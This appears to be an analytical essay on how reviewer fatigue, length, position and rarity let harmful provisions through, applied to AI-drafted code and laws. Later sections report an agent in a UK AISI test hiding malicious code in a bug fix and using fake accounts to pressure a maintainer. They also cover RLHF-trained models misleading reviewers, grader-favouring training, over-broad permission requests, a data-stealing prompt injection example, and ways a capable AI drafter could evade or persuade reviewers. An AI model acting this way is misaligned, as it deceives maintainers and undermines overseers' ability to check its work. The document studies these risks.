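Voters with too much to decide tend to vote no. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, studied voters who faced the same contest at different places on the ballot. Their data came from San Diego County, California, where everyone votes on the same statewide propositions but some people have more local contests to decide first.

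The more decisions voters had already faced, the more often they left a contest blank or took a shortcut. The shortcut was to pick the first name listed in a candidate race and to vote no on a proposition. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this fatigue, there would have been 8% fewer blank votes, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

The second figure makes the effect sound larger than it is. Fatigue changes few votes, so it can defeat a proposition only when the result is close. In an earlier version, Nicholson (2011) reported that 8 of 124 statewide propositions had margins that narrow. The second figure is also based on the assumption that voters in the rest of California tire the way San Diego voters do.

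Statewide evidence is less clear. Between 1958 and 2012, being listed at the top of the ballot had essentially no effect on a California proposition's level of approval, although fatigue should have given it an advantage. Voters did approve fewer propositions on long ballots than on short ones, which is more consistent with fatigue, but long ballots might contain weaker proposals. The San Diego comparison avoids this problem because it follows the same proposition across different ballots.

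Two studies from 2025 confirm that voters use shortcuts. California sets the order of candidates in local elections by drawing letters at random. *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) analysed 23,000 of these contests and found that being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by about 1.5 percentage points. The advantage was close to zero in elections for mayor and reached about 4 points for obscure posts such as public finance officer. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) analysed more than 29,000 contests and also found that first-listed candidates did better. Both studies cover California in roughly the same years, so they are not independent.

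But neither result is evidence of fatigue. Moving a name to the top of one contest does not change how many decisions a voter has already made. The gap between mayors and finance officers looks more like rational neglect, with voters learning about the candidates when the office seems important enough. The San Diego data are still the main evidence that voters use such shortcuts more as they tire.

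### Why the default decides who gains

Examiners with less time approve more, while voters with more to decide approve less. A simple explanation for both results is that fatigue and time pressure push reviewers towards whatever takes the least effort, which differs between institutions. The results would conflict only if these pressures made people more agreeable or more suspicious in general.

The easiest course for a patent examiner is to grant the application. A grant needs almost no written justification, whereas a refusal needs a search and a reasoned argument. A vague refusal saves little work, because the applicant can answer it and the file comes back to the examiner. The law also requires her to grant if she cannot find a ground for refusal in the time she has.

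Marking yes or no on a ballot takes the same physical effort, but a voter who does not understand a proposition can vote no to keep things as they are, without working out what the change would do. Fox and Hounds Daily's *Long Ballot Blues* quotes Augenblick and Nicholson giving a similar explanation, that people tired of choosing prefer to preserve the status quo.

The status quo alone cannot explain the patent results, because a grant creates a new legal right. Least effort explains both and also fits some of the other records.

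| Reviewer | Easiest course | Who gains from poor scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Grant the application | The applicant |
| Voter on a proposition | Vote no or leave it blank | Opponents of the change |
| Voter in an obscure race | Pick the first name | The first candidate on the list |
| Large shareholder | Follow the adviser | Whichever side the adviser supports |
| Software buyer | Click to accept | The seller |

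The table should perhaps also include the reviewers of AI-written code whose approval rate rose with experience, since approving a change takes less work than explaining what is wrong with it.

None of these studies tested the explanation directly. Examiners and voters differ in many ways besides the default. Examiners are paid specialists with quotas, and they had less time for each case, whereas the voters had more decisions to make. A better test would keep the reviewers and the workload the same and change only which answer was easier. For instance, the Patent Office could require a random group of examiners to justify each grant in writing, as well as each refusal. If the explanation is right, cutting examiners' hours should raise this group's grant rate less than that of other examiners.

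If it holds, a heavy workload for reviewers can hurt a drafter who wants approval. The sponsor of a ballot proposition would prefer a short ballot, and an opponent could lower the proposition's chances by adding other questions ahead of it, even sensible ones.

An institution that fears hidden provisions could therefore make refusing easier than approving, for example by requiring a written reason for every approval. Tired reviewers would then refuse some good proposals too, as San Diego's voters may have done.

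## Experiments with planted clauses and planted commands

Patent and voting records show what reviewers decided, but seldom whether they were right. Experiments with planted items can show both, because the researchers know which item is harmful.

### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command or, in "auto mode", let a classifier (a program that sorts commands into safe and risky) decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the planted-command test with 1,053 paid testers, which also measured how the classifier did on the same commands.

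A research vendor hired professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one routine permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

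The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and would have allowed six that a tester blocked. Both caught 137 commands, and both missed 110.

If a person had checked whatever the classifier let through, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped six of the classifier's 116 misses, while a 13.6% catch rate would have meant stopping about 16. People and the classifier seem to have trouble with the same cases, perhaps because some commands or sessions made the danger harder to see.

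The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A drafter who could choose when to send a harmful request would therefore benefit from waiting. To deter such a drafter, the penalty would have to be about five times the gain at a 17% catch rate and nineteen times the gain at 5%.

The decline accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved 874. Most testers were careless, or did not recognise the danger, long before they could have been tired.

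The decline may not be due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the data cannot show any individual getting worse. Anthropic also does not say that the length of a session or the point at which the command appeared was randomly assigned. Suppose half the testers are careful and catch 29% of dangerous commands, the other half are careless and catch 5%, and neither group ever tires. Testers would catch 17% on average early in a session, but if only the careless ones click fast enough to get through 50 prompts, the rate after 50 prompts would be 5%. Randomly choosing when the command appears would rule out this explanation, as long as every tester stayed long enough to see it.

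The artificial setting could have biased the catch rate in either direction. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which gave them less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

The experiment also used commands that were plainly dangerous. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) worries about a less obvious attack, in which a malicious software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a particular tool before running the tests, and the tool steals the user's data. The command looks like ordinary preparation, so people would presumably catch it less often than the 13.6% of the time seen in the experiment. Willison is not sure how any version of auto mode could stop it.

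A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. The testers probably refused few, given that users approve 97% of prompts in everyday use. The classifier's 89% catch rate might be partly due to a tendency to refuse too readily, which would also block harmless commands.

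Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result a week before making auto mode the default for most individual subscribers. Willison accepts that people click through prompts but wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, wrote attacks meant to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But Apollo's test did not include human reviewers.

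Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved commands themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too wide for any of these problems to close.

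### A first-born child in the terms of service

A command takes a few seconds to read, but Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested what people do with a text that takes a quarter of an hour. They invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. Under its terms of service, NameDrop would share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and users would hand over their first-born child as payment.

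Participants could click a button to skip the privacy policy, and 74% did. They could not skip the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and 93% agreed to them. By the researchers' count, 98% missed the planted clauses.

*Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports that the same two researchers repeated the experiment in 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. This time the planted clause required users to give up a kidney, or a hand, foot or eyeball if they had no working kidney to spare. Of the participants, 417 (83.4%) agreed to the terms. Four people mentioned the clause when the researchers asked about their concerns. The median participant spent 32 seconds on the terms, long enough to read about 160 words at a brisk speed, or 3% of the text.

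The 98% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers assumed that people who did not mention the clause had missed it. Some might have seen it, taken it for a joke that no court would enforce, and agreed without commenting. In the second experiment, 83 people refused the terms but only four mentioned the kidney, so most probably refused for other reasons. Those who refused had not read for longer than those who agreed, whereas in the first experiment they had read for about 90 seconds longer. The reading times are better evidence, because nobody can read 4,741 words in 32 seconds.

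Both experiments gave everyone a long text, so neither can show that people would have read a short one. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which people who saw a 451-word privacy policy on their screens spent close to a minute on it, enough to read about two thirds. The participants over 50 averaged 81 seconds on terms ten times as long, enough to read less than a tenth. If people set aside roughly a minute whatever the length, a drafter can hide a clause by adding text around it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the participants and the documents were different.

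Participants described policies as boring, complicated and in the way of what they wanted to do. That sounds more like rational neglect than fatigue, since they had only one or two documents to deal with. They also seem to have overestimated how much they read. Asked about real services such as Facebook, the older group reported spending 12 to 13 minutes on the terms. Legislators who say how carefully they read a bill may also be sincerely overestimating.

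NameDrop tests only concealment. Participants could refuse without losing anything they needed, so the drafter had no leverage over them. They had little reason to read, which made the planted clause harder to catch, but anyone who reached it could understand it at once. Most readers would not have understood the 1999 clause on sound recordings even after reading it twice.

### The last file in the list

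A drafter who cannot make a text longer may still be able to choose where to put a provision. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, studied the effect of position in computer code, which reviewers usually see as a list of changed files in alphabetical order. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a defect, which the researchers did not mention. They swapped these two files for a random group of participants.

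One defect was in a rule for customer discounts. According to the explanatory comment, customers at membership level 2 should get a discount, but the code left them out. When this file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. Fregnan and colleagues describe this as 64% lower odds, meaning that the ratio of participants who found the defect to those who missed it fell from 34:22 to 18:32. The share of participants who found it fell by less, about two fifths.

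The other defect was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program overcharge for shipping to the UK. Participants found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% of the time in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that an experienced programmer can recognise a missing "break" as a familiar pattern, whereas finding the discount defect requires reading the comment, understanding the code and noticing that they disagree. If so, position should matter a great deal in legal texts, where a provision's effect often depends on another document. But the experiment is too small to rule out that position had the same effect on both defects.

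The participants kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Afterwards, 73% said that the file's position had not affected whether they found the discount defect. The participants may have been more patient than average, since most of the 372 people who opened the experiment either didn't finish it or put in too little effort to be counted.

Random assignment makes this the cleanest evidence that reviewers are less likely to catch a harmful item near the end, at least for some kinds of harm. The whole change was only about 250 lines long, so the effect does not require a very long text. The cause is less clear. Reviewers might get tired, lose patience or have too much to remember by the fifth file. A drafter can easily exploit the effect. Fregnan and colleagues moved the files by renaming them, and anyone who submits code can do the same.

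Large-scale records give weaker support. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 sets of changes from 182 software projects. Of the files listed first, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The difference is small, and position may not have caused it, because alphabetical order is not random and only large changes have a thirtieth file.

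Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a change reduced the odds of any one file getting a comment by about 8.7%, so 20 extra files would cut those odds to about a sixth. This fits the idea that padding protects a bad provision, but comments may be a poor measure of what reviewers catch. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later, and bug rates were lowest in changes of around ten files, not in the smallest changes.

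### When harm is rare

A user who approves commands all day may see hundreds of harmless ones for each dangerous one. The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied the same situation with pictures in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. They asked people to look for a target among other objects and varied how often it appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

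Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation, that someone who has pressed the "nothing there" key a hundred times may press it again by reflex and realise a moment later that there was a target. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. But in harder searches, with pictures resembling X-rayed luggage, people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The reflex could still matter for approval prompts, because a command may have deleted the user's files by the time she realises what she clicked. A short delay before approved commands run would let her cancel at least the commands she approved by reflex.

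The best test of experts took place in a hospital. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added the mammograms slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw, up from the usual 0.3%. The radiologists, who had agreed to take part, missed 30% of the cancers, and none reported recognising a planted case.

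Nine months after the last planted case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, and this time they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in ordinary work, and at least one found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible to somebody who expected to see them.

The two conditions differed in more than rarity. In the second, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, which would make the improvement more impressive. But knowing that somebody would mark their answers might have made them more careful. Either way, it is hard to explain by fatigue why they did better over three hours of continuous test cases than in their normal work.

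The rarity effect has held up well in other experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers demanded much more evidence before reporting one, an effect of about 1.8 standard deviations. Rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from harmless objects. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were no more resistant than novices.

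The true effect may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention. The two explanations may be compatible, because a searcher whose mind has wandered and who answers "nothing there" by default will appear in the totals to be demanding more evidence.

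If the problem is a higher threshold for objecting, urging reviewers to be more vigilant will make them catch more but also object to more harmless items. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and having two people search together, and reports that only one worked. That remedy mixed in bursts of frequent targets and told people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant known cases to measure how many cancers their radiologists miss.

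Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A user who approves a command and sees her work continue normally gets similar feedback each time, although no one has shown that it has the same effect.

Rarity may therefore explain part of the decline in Anthropic's experiment. A tester who reaches the fifty-first prompt has clicked 50 times and has also learned from 50 examples that the prompts are harmless. An experimenter could separate the effects of repetition and rarity by giving every tester 100 prompts, with 20 dangerous ones for one group and one for the other. If both groups got worse at the same rate, the cause would be repetition. If the first group stayed alert, the cause would be rarity, and shorter sessions alone would not fix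 the problem.

A particular kind of harm can be much rarer than harm in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a luggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A congressional aide may see objectionable clauses every year, but see one that allows access to tax returns only once in a career.

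### From pictures and code to legislation

Expressed as catch rates, the experiments that compared two conditions look like this.

| Planted item | Easier condition | Harder condition | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command | Early in the session | After 50 or more prompts | 17% → 5% |
| Discount defect | In the first of five files | In the last file | 61% → 36% |
| Missing "break" | In the first of five files | In the last file | 52% → 43% |
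| Target in a picture | In half the pictures | In 1% of the pictures | 93% → 70% |
| Cancer in a mammogram | In half the cases | In 1% of the cases | 88% → 70% |

A drafter who floods a reviewer with harmless requests benefits from both repetition and rarity, since each extra request gives the reviewer more to check and makes the harmful one a smaller share of the total. Burying a clause in a long bill relies on length and position, and perhaps also on rarity if nearly all the other provisions are routine. Nobody has measured these effects together. Multiplying them would be a mistake, because the same lapse of attention may cause several of them, and once a reviewer has missed a clause for one reason, the others add nothing.

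The experiments provide almost no evidence about leverage, because participants never lost much by refusing. They provide little evidence about deadlines either. Caruso and colleagues compared searches limited to less than six seconds per picture with searches that had no limit, and found no reliable difference in how far rarity shifted people's judgement. But searching a picture under a time limit is very different from having one night to read 3,000 pages.

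None of these experiments tested expert ratifiers on a real legal package with a deadline, and it is hard to guess whether they would do better or worse than the participants. The tax-return clause of 2004 is mixed evidence, since a tax lawyer saw the problem at once but 17 aides had reportedly let it through. Radiologists, the only experts tested at their real jobs, knew what kind of thing they were looking for, which is an advantage legislative staff lack.

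Evans's method would be difficult to copy in a legislature, because a clause planted in a live bill might become law, whereas the hospital's system kept the planted mammograms out of the official records. Researchers could instead give committee staff an old spending package with a few altered sections, and randomly vary its length, the position of the alterations and the time allowed. They would have to exclude staff who remembered the original. The consequences of refusing the package would be harder to imitate, since the staff would not believe that the government was about to shut down.

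## Whether AI drafters use these tactics

Coding agents provide the best evidence on how people treat AI-drafted proposals. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take actions such as running a command, but reject 39% of its plans. A plan describes how the agent would carry out a task, and the user sees it before the work starts.

An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show poor review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, while a user who refused 30 requests at random would approve 97% and probably stop none of the harmful ones. Anthropic's planted-command test is better evidence that users approve requests carelessly.

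Users may scrutinize plans more closely than individual requests because there are fewer plans and each one determines a lot of the agent's work. Reviewing two hundred requests at five seconds each takes about 17 minutes, probably longer than most people spend on a plan, but five seconds is not enough to work out what a script does. A plan is also written in ordinary language, so the user can judge it without understanding every command. If the user rejects it, the agent can quickly write another.

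The 39% does not measure how often users catch problems, because someone who rejects a plan may only want a different design. A plan also bundles several steps together, and Anthropic's figures do not show how often users notice one harmful step in an otherwise good plan.

Many users have stopped deciding case by case and in effect approve a package of actions before anyone has written it. In June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

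### Who reads AI-written code

Developers usually propose a change to a shared program through a "pull request", a set of edits that someone with authority over the project accepts ("merges") or declines. GitHub, a site that hosts such projects, reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

AI-written code changes are not consistently longer than the ones people write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that at one software company, the median AI-written change was 66 lines and the median for other changes was 41. But in open-source projects, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found medians of 90 lines for agents and 88 for people, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that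 agents changed slightly fewer lines. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of the same dataset reach opposite conclusions about size, depending on which agents and projects they include. If agents generally padded their changes, these studies would probably show it more clearly.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents. It found no recorded review of any kind for 61% of them, and a review from a person for only about 16%. But in projects that received changes from both agents and people, the rates of human review were similar. A person reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's.

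In those projects, 26% of human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix an error, compared with under 2% of those on people's changes. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much reviewers evaluated the agents' work.

A developer may have read the code even if there is no record of it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that if the developer checks the code in conversation with the agent before opening the pull request, the pull request won't show it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 58% of the merged agent changes in one curated set went through within six minutes. Developers had probably read some of these changes already but not others, and in some cases a program did the merging.

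Reviewers also don't accept everything an agent sends. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that 83% of changes from OpenAI's Codex were merged, compared with 43% from GitHub's Copilot. Differences in how people use the two agents may explain part of that gap.

A study by He and colleagues followed one company for 28 months, so it shows more clearly how review changes as AI-written code arrives. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 AI had written about 90% of the changes. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

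The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. But there were so many more changes that people still commented on roughly two thirds more of them than before.

Changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review once He and colleagues controlled for author, month and size, and they drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers seem to have reviewed everybody's code less because they were overloaded, not because they especially trusted AI. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance about ordinary bugs but very little about concealment, because people don't reverse a harmful provision they haven't noticed.

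Open-source AI research projects show a similar effect of volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less human review where there was more evidence of AI automation, but the gap between AI and other changes disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The contributors who submitted the most, selected regardless of whether they used AI, had review rates below 30%.

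Overload may not be the whole explanation. The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied became more willing to approve agents' code in 2025, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June. Overload alone should have affected both. The agents may have improved, or reviewers may have got used to them. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people gave AI-written code 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, so agents' changes can get unusually careful review when reviewers have time.

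### AI text in lawmaking

The Associated Press reported in 2023 that Ramiro Rosário, a city council member in Porto Alegre, had ChatGPT write an ordinance from a 49-word prompt and put it to 35 colleagues without telling them its origin. The ordinance stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters, and the council passed it unanimously. Rosário then revealed how it had been written, saying it would never have come to a vote if he had disclosed this earlier. The councillors could read everything they were approving, so this was not a buried provision, but some of them might have read the ordinance more closely had they known ChatGPT wrote it.

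Undisclosed AI text has since become more common in parliaments. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a program to tell older parliamentary texts from AI-written versions of them, then ran it on newer texts. In Sweden, it flagged 0.03% of members' motions from 2021–22 and 6.5% of those from 2025–26. In the UK, it flagged 2.1% of written statements from early 2026, though nobody has to approve these statements.

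The program wrongly flagged almost no texts from before ChatGPT's release, so the rise is probably real. None of the texts disclosed any use of AI, so the study shows that ratifiers in Sweden now receive AI-written proposals without knowing it. But the program detects style, and Suvanto and colleagues did not examine what the motions would do if they passed, so the study does not show that any of them contained a hidden provision.

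### When a person gives the order

An AI system might hide a provision because a person told it to, because its training rewarded whatever won approval, or because it was pursuing an aim of its own. The first reason is the simplest, and models can follow instructions to hide things. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws to test ways of catching the flaws.

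In *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier describe how a lobbyist might use AI to create "microlegislation", small changes to a legal text that serve a narrow interest. The AI system would propose changes and predict whether a human reader would recognise them as substantive. It would then estimate how much each change was worth to the client and work out which legislators to approach.

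Lobbyists already search by hand for changes to bills that would benefit their clients. Sanders and Schneier draw on the political scientist Amy McKay, who documented lobbyists' comments becoming amendments to the US health care bill of 2009. They predict that AI would make the search easier, so that changes of smaller value would be worth looking for, and in more bills. They report no case of a lobbyist using AI this way. Such cases would be hard to find, because an amendment may not show who or what wrote it.

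A stranger can also plant the instruction in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test of 720 such attacks. None succeeded against three Anthropic models in auto mode, while about 42 succeeded against an OpenAI model whose actions another automatic reviewer checked. These attacks aimed at theft and fraud, but an agent that obeys a stranger could also be made to hide something in a draft.

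### When training rewards approval

A system can learn to hide problems without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent's change breaks a rarely used feature, and reviewers approve the change 60% of the time if the summary mentions this and 80% of the time if it doesn't. Training that rewards approval will make the omission more common. If reviewers discovered the omission in half the cases and refused those changes, the approval rate for summaries that leave it out would fall to 40%, below the rate for honest ones. In this example, training favours honest summaries once reviewers catch more than a quarter of the omissions.

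Wen and colleagues (2024) found this kind of learning in an early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used human feedback to train models to answer questions about a text and to write programs. Reviewers, who had three to ten minutes to judge each result, accepted wrong answers more often after the models were trained, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs, although the models had not become better at the tasks. Without being asked to, the models also wrote programs that were harder to read, and their faulty programs were more likely to pass the simple tests that reviewers wrote. The models were much weaker than today's, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it is now.

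More recent work suggests that training can make a model favour the grader's preferences in particular. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and the model's user or developer preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used that style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 points.

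This gap tended to grow during training. It stayed small when the documents set the user against the developer and no grader was involved. Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, for example whether a model would break a promise in order to finish a task. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

A model like this would presumably write reassuring summaries if it believed reviewers rewarded them. Højmark and colleagues did not test that, and released models also go through safety training. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current AI systems routinely downplay issues to score well.

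What training teaches also depends on what reviewers reward, and in software they don't seem to reward length. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, for every agent studied. An agent trained to get its code merged would have a reason to keep its changes small.

Pull requests with misleading descriptions also tend to be accepted less often. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared what 23,247 agent pull requests did with what their descriptions said. It flagged 1.7% as clear mismatches, and project maintainers accepted 28% of these, compared with 80% of the rest. Much of this gap is due to Copilot, which produced more than half of the mismatches and had hardly any of them accepted. For the other four agents combined, maintainers accepted about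 62% of the mismatches and 82% of the rest.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of their changes generally fit the code well. Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions that matched the code poorly or only in part, and most of the mismatches would not help a drafter hide something. The most common problem, at 45%, was claiming changes that the agent had not made. Another 22% understated the scope of the change by omitting something significant. Some of those omissions could conceal a change from a reviewer, but the study does not show that any agent intended this.

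These studies measure only the mismatches that a fairly simple comparison can detect. Gong and colleagues' method missed nearly half of the mismatches that human annotators found in a test sample. It would probably also miss the problem in a summary that mentioned every file but glossed over one consequence. A reviewer might miss it too, so training could still favour such summaries.

### Malicious code in a bug fix

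In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

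An AI agent hid malicious code inside what looked like an ordinary bug fix, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The maintainer therefore faced a harmful change bundled with a useful one. AISI says nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

This is the closest documented case to an AI system burying a provision on its own initiative. No documented case shows an AI system doing so in a law, a contract or a company's rules.

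Even here, AISI had set the challenge, and the agent chose only how to try to solve it. The case is therefore weak evidence that models pursue aims of their own, but the maintainer would have ended up with the same malicious code whoever had set the goal.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. Nearly all the unauthorised actions came from Mythos 5, and most of those from one sustained effort, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

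A more charitable explanation is that the agent thought the people were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model did often reason this way, but on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

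Earlier evidence was more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research in the four models tested. Anthropic wrote in its first account of auto mode that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice, and that the incidents in its internal log came from overeager attempts to help.

An overeager agent can still bundle unnecessary permissions into a request. In an example from Anthropic's August post, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but an automatic check blocked it. A hurried approver might have seen that the role gave the requested access and missed everything else it allowed. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude was trying to hide the extra powers.

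### A drafter far abler than its reviewers

One cautious maintainer was enough to stop the malicious code in AISI's test, but AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A much more capable drafter might succeed by predicting which clauses reviewers would read and which they would assume were routine, then placing and wording a provision to avoid scrutiny.

Suppose there are 20 ways to write a clause that all have the same legal effect. Reviewers would catch the most obvious version 65% of the time, the least obvious 5% of the time, and the average one 35% of the time. A drafter that can't predict what reviewers will catch chooses at random and is caught 35% of the time, while one that can predict it chooses the least obvious version and is caught 5% of the time. A penalty of about twice the gain from getting the clause through would deter the first drafter,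 but it would take a penalty of nineteen times the gain to deter the second.

A drafter that submits thousands of proposals a day can learn to predict what reviewers will notice by tracking which proposals they question, without any special insight into human psychology. Developers of coding agents already have records of this sort, since every approval or refusal gives a little evidence of what users notice.

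Once reviewers have the text, they can choose at random which provisions to read, which makes their choices harder to predict. But this doesn't help them understand what they read. A drafter that knows more law than they do can write a clause whose effect they will misjudge even after studying it.

The ratifier can also use an AI reviewer, which could read the whole text and might know as much law as the drafter. In Anthropic's planted-command test, an AI reviewer stopped many more of the dangerous commands than people did. If both sides have systems of similar ability, most of the drafter's advantage disappears.

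This reply depends on the AI reviewer being independent. If anybody can use the same reviewer, a drafter can test versions of a clause privately and submit one that passes. If the drafter and the reviewer are copies of one model, they may share blind spots or a hidden aim. The drafter might also persuade the reviewer to approve a clause. Anthropic designed its automatic check to guard against this by withholding the agent's own explanations. The check receives what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, and it performed worse in testing when it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions.

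A ratifier could also refuse anything she does not understand. This is more practical with AI drafts than it is for Congress, because a rewrite may take minutes and another company's system can produce it. If she can get a simpler version from another system, she has little reason to accept a bad rider, unless she faces a deadline or only the first system can do the work.

A reviewer who refuses any clause she doesn't understand will still let through clauses she wrongly believes she understands. The good proposals she rejects may also be the ones she wanted a more capable drafter for.

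Organisations under pressure to produce may not accept that loss. The company that He and colleagues studied began routing some changes through AI review and automatic approval rather than slowing down until its reviewers caught up.

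## Finding the consequential clause in the text of a package

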